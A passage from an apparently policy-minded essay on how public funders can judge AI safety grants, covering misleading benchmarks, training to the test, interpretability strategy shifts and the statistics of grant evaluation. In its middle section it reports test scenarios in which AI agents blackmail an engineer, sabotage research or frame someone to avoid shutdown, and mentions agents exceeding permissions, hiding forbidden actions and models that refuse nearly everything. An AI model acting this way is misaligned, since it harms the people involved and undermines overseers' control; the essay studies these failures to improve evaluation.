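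Comparing different models can also mislead a funder about a method that changes one model. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it also depends on the accuracy itself. In one form, it is the sum of a calibration error and *c*(1 − *c*), averaged over the model's answers, where *c* is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.24 and 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. The score can still show that a new method has improved a single model's calibration if that model's accuracy has not changed.

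Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule to hold the model constant would last, because later researchers have ignored such rules. A public funder has more power to enforce the rule because it can put it in the grant agreement. If a team reports that its method cut the share of tasks in which an agent exceeds its permissions from 20% to 12%, the funder should ask whether the team also changed models. If the new model exceeds its permissions in 13% of tasks without the method, only one percentage point of the reduction is due to the method, and the other seven are due to the AI company's new model.

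### Tests that disagree with one another

A benchmark that produced random numbers would correlate weakly with capability, so a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data from the safetywashing study and finds that most of the benchmarks that correlate weakly with capability also correlate weakly with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests that agree closely. "Safety" evidently covers several different things, and a team can choose the one on which its method does best.

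Desai and colleagues studied this more broadly, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable results. Among the rest, benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, especially those for bias, refusing harmful requests and recognising unsafe content. The way a benchmark scores answers also mattered more than its subject, as benchmarks that use a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same topic did.

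Desai and colleagues point out that tests may agree only weakly because they measure different things, not because they are poor tests. A model can treat men and women alike and still be unfair to immigrants. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous are separate skills, and models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. A grantee who reports only refusals could therefore raise the score with a model that refuses nearly everything.

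Wang and colleagues found a benchmark with just this weakness. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide which records are unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

2*π* / (1 + *π*).

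In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, would be only 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

The main score in AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and leaves out whether the agent refused. An agent that tries to do harm but fails through incompetence can therefore look safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm result of the 18 models and was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge.

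A funder's easiest safeguard is to run a trivial method, such as always refusing or always raising the alarm, on every test before accepting a result. If the trivial method scores nearly as well as the grantee's, the test measures too little. The funder should also ask for at least one test that the grantee's method could plausibly make worse, such as whether the model still answers harmless questions.

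### Tests the grantee has not trained on

A good benchmark can become a poor measure once a team trains on similar cases. Anthropic ran into this while trying to stop its models from blackmailing people. In the company's fictional test scenarios, an AI agent could achieve its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on several kinds of data, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and tested how often it still misbehaved.

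| Extra training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

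The last two methods did equally well on the test scenarios but differed in Anthropic's separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic also used test-like scenarios to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

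If a public funder had paid for the 85-million-token version and judged it by the blackmail test, it would have recorded a fall from 22% to 1% and perhaps renewed the grant. It would also have lost a useful warning, because the test could no longer reveal the wider problem. Anthropic wrote both the test and the audit, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the audit covers a finite set of failures. But a company has little to gain from reporting that its first remedy was too narrow, which makes the finding more credible.

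Training towards a benchmark can sometimes produce a broader improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents tried to improve several public benchmarks at once while keeping most of the target model's general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in conversational audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

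Optimising for several tests at once may have made it harder to exploit the quirks of any one test, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. A funder that saw only the improved scores could not have told the agents' lasting improvements from Anthropic's narrow one. In both cases the evidence came from tests that were not used in training, so a funder needs its own tests that are kept out of training.

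The funder could commission an outside group to write these tests when it awards the grant, and keep them secret until the end. The group could start with small changes to a familiar scenario, which take little work. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so changing names can be enough to expose a narrow fix. The group could also use planted faults with known answers, which have the limits already described for contests.

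Repeated attempts make a test easier to pass by luck. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing, a team that submits 20 independent versions has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The funder should allow one attempt, or two if the first fails for a technical reason, and then retire the test. It should write a new one for the next round, because grantees talk to each other.

### When a good team changes direction

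Hidden tests work best when everyone still agrees on the goal, but research goals can change. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how a neural network works by breaking it into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, with more focus on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

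Lindsey gives several reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text is proving more practical, and monitors that Anthropic runs on its models now build on such tools. They are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The need for them has also grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes will miss more of what it does. Anthropic also needed to investigate why AI systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

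Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. A talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends measuring progress with tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

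Two leading teams reaching the same view is some evidence that the change was sensible, but it is weaker than it looks because both work for companies that have to make current products safe, and they read each other's papers. A public funder might even conclude that the long-term work now needs its money more, since two of the richest sponsors have cut back. That depends on why they cut back. If full explanation is failing, more money will not help much, but if it merely takes longer than a company can wait, a government is the natural sponsor. Lindsey's account includes some of both reasons.

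A grant for this kind of work would be hard to score at the end. The work failed at its original aim of explaining a model completely, but it would almost certainly meet its new aim, because the team chose that aim when it already knew what its tools could do. Scoring the work before and after the change separately would be fairer. For the earlier work, reviewers can ask how much the team learned about the original problem and how long it carried on after the evidence no longer supported its approach. For the later work, the team should write down a new target and a new test on the day it changes course.

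Reviewers should also ask which parts of the work other people can reuse. A tool built to explain every part of a model may turn out to be good at finding the cause of one bad action, which is useful even if nobody finishes the full explanation. The funder should neither reward nor penalise a change of direction in itself. A team that expects to lose points for changing direction will continue in the wrong one until the grant runs out.

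### Credit for negative results

If changing course is sometimes right, a funder also has to value the result that prompted the change. The Google DeepMind team published negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, so other teams using them could decide whether to continue. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt is similarly useful because other labs can learn from it that thousands of examples of good behaviour may barely change a model.

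The value of a negative result depends on what other people would have done without it. If five teams each plan to spend £200,000 on an approach, and four of them drop it because of a £150,000 study, the study frees £800,000 for better ideas. It saves nothing if nobody was going to try the approach.

A negative result should also come from an experiment large enough to detect a real effect. Suppose a method halves an agent's rate of sabotage, from 20% to 10%. A team that runs 50 tasks with the method and 50 without it has only about a 30% chance of detecting the improvement, so it will usually report, wrongly, that the method does not work. For an 80% chance, it would need about 200 tasks with the method and 200 without it. When the tasks are cheap to run, a funder should not accept a negative result from the smaller experiment.

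Three conditions would make the credit hard to abuse:

- The team described the experiment, and what would count as failure, before running it.
- The method worked on an easy case, so the failure was not just a programming error.
- The team published the code and data, so that somebody who disagrees can try again.

A negative result that meets the programme's standards should count as much as a positive one in the final assessment and in the team's next application. Otherwise, teams will not publish their failures and other grantees will repeat them.

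### A short rubric and an example

A funder can combine these checks in a rubric with five criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Desai and colleagues' benchmark study is a good one to test the rubric on, because public money supported some of the research and the data is published. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author, acknowledges support from the NSF and from ARPA-H, the health research agency.

| Criterion | What earns 2 points | Score for the benchmark study |
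|---|---|---|
| Safety value | It helps with a safety problem that better models would not solve by themselves | 2: shows which safety tests may be measuring something else |
| Holds up elsewhere | Outsiders confirm it on tests or data the team did not use | 1: similar results for older and newer models, but only the team's own checks |
| Open to checking | Outsiders can repeat the main result from published material | 2: released every model's outputs and scores |
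| Use by others | Somebody outside the team has changed a decision because of it | Too early: published in September 2026 |
| Candour | It reports failures and limits that could change the conclusion | 2: explains the excluded benchmarks and other possible causes of weak agreement |

The study gets 7 points out of 8, with one criterion left for later. The missing point would be cheap to earn because the original work took about 1,050 hours on one type of advanced processor. At an assumed $3 an hour, an outside group could repeat all of it for roughly $3,000 in computing, plus staff time. The "candour" score is generous in one respect, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing capability tests, though they say future work could.

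Reviewers should consider the individual scores as well as the total. A project with full marks for openness and candour but none for safety value is honestly reported capability research, and a safety funder should not renew its grant. For a theory project, "use by others" might mean that another theorist has built on a result, and a proof checker or an independent mathematician could verify the result.

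A high score still does not show that the NSF's money made the difference. Koyejo also lists seven other sources of support, including the MacArthur Foundation, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Another author did part of the work as a Microsoft intern, and others had support from Microsoft or Coefficient Giving. Each of those sponsors could count the paper among its successes. To find out what one programme added, evaluators need to compare the people it funded with people it did not.

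### Following the applicants who lost

A programme can prepare for this comparison with very little money if it starts before the first deadline. It should keep every reviewer's original scores, the final ranking and the reasons for any departure from it. The application form should require applicants to let the funder contact them for five years, whether or not they win. It should also record their publications, their other funding and how much time they already spend on safety research, because nobody can reconstruct this information reliably later.

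A voluntary survey could badly distort the estimate of the programme's effect. Suppose 20 of 41 rejected finalists continue alignment research and 21 give up. If 18 of those who continued reply, but only 6 of those who gave up, 75% of respondents will have continued, compared with 49% of all rejected finalists. The grants would then seem less effective than they were. Paying people to reply helps, as does checking public records such as publications and job pages.

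The funder should choose its outcomes before it sees any data. An evaluator who tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "effect" of a programme that did nothing. Two or three main outcomes are enough, for example:

- whether the proposed project went ahead within 18 months, with or without the grant
- the share of the lead researcher's time spent on safety research after two years
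- the rubric score of the applicant's best safety work after three years, from reviewers who do not know who won

Companies already publish some goals in this way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal from February 2026, due by January 1, 2027, to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's safeguards. The method had to do this at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for such discoveries. Anthropic says it met the goal on October 6, and it keeps a public record of changes to its goals. Stating the comparison and the date in advance made the goal much easier to check. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and its test was whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves plenty of room for opinion. A public programme should name an outside evaluator when it sets the goal.

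### What one round can detect

The UK AI Security Institute funded 60 projects in the Alignment Project's first round and rejected 41 finalists. If a lottery had decided which of the 101 finalists won, the smallest effect an evaluator could reliably detect, in standard deviations, would be

2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 0.57.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For a yes-or-no outcome where the answer is yes for about half the losers, 0.57 standard deviations is 28 percentage points. If half the losers were still working on alignment after two years, around 78% of the winners would have to be for the study to have that 80% chance of detecting the difference.

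Reviewers chose the winners, however, so the evaluator would have to use regression discontinuity, which compares applicants on either side of the cutoff. That method needs a larger sample because winning and scoring well go together, and it is hard to separate their effects. If *ρ* is the correlation between an applicant's score and winning, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − *ρ*²).

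When scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is in the middle, *ρ*² is about 0.64 and the factor is 2.75. The smallest detectable effect is multiplied by the square root of 2.75, which raises it to about 0.94 standard deviations, or 47 percentage points. To detect an effect, an evaluator would need nearly every winner to be working on alignment, compared with half the losers. Even this estimate assumes that outcomes rise linearly with scores and that the board funded proposals strictly in order of score. An evaluator who used only applicants close to the cutoff would have fewer people to compare and could detect only larger effects.

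Useful grants could easily have a much smaller effect. Keeping an extra ten people in every hundred in alignment research would be valuable, but that is an effect of only 0.2 standard deviations. With one round and a full lottery, an evaluator would detect an effect of that size about one time in six, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be almost no evidence that the grants had failed. The 41 finalists had also received a month of help from the institute, so the comparison measures only what the money added to that help.

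Better data can partly substitute for a larger sample. If something measured at application, such as earlier time spent on safety research, has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, adjusting for it lowers the smallest detectable effect by a fifth. With a full lottery, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 0.57 to about 0.45.

### Pooling rounds and holding lotteries

Most of the improvement has to come from more applicants. The table assumes several rounds, or several countries, each with 60 winners and 41 rejected finalists. The last column is for a smaller lottery, in which reviewers fund the best 40 finalists, reject the weakest 21 and draw 20 winners from the 40 in the middle.

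| Rounds or countries combined | Lottery among all finalists | Regression discontinuity | Lottery among the middle 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The smaller lottery can detect effects only slightly smaller than regression discontinuity can, but its result is easier to trust. The evaluator does not have to guess how outcomes would have risen with scores, or worry that a board member moved a favourite above the cutoff. The lottery also lets reviewers keep the proposals they are sure about. Like regression discontinuity, it is most informative about applicants near the cutoff.

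No safety programme is likely to run eight identical rounds, so countries would have to combine their results. Canada and Australia already help pay for Britain's competition. If they and others later ran their own competitions, they could agree on one application form, one scoring scale and the same main outcomes. They could also let one evaluator hold the data and compare winners and losers within each competition before averaging the results, as Howell did with 428 energy competitions. Otherwise, a country with stronger applicants and more generous funding would make grants look more effective than they are.

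The average effect of a grant could hide differences between applicants. A grant may change a researcher's career in a country with no other safety funder but have no effect on one in San Francisco. The partners should therefore record what other funding each applicant could get. With eight rounds of data, they could begin to compare applicants who had access to other funding with those who didn't, though they could detect only a large difference.

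The British Academy's lottery for small grants is already a randomised experiment on the effect of funding. If 200 of the roughly 660 applications in each draw won, one round would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.24 standard deviations, and four rounds would be enough to detect one of about 0.12. The Academy has so far published more about who applies and wins than about what the grants achieve. The Volkswagen Foundation, which funds science as well as the humanities, also has a fair comparison group in the proposals that lost its "Experiment!" draws.

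The Academy can detect small effects because it makes many small grants. A safety funder could copy this with first-phase grants of £50,000 for newcomers. Choosing 100 winners by lottery from 300 sound proposals would cost £5 million, less than a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund, and the funder could detect an effect of 0.34 standard deviations in one round. The result would apply to small grants for newcomers, and much less to £1 million grants for established teams.
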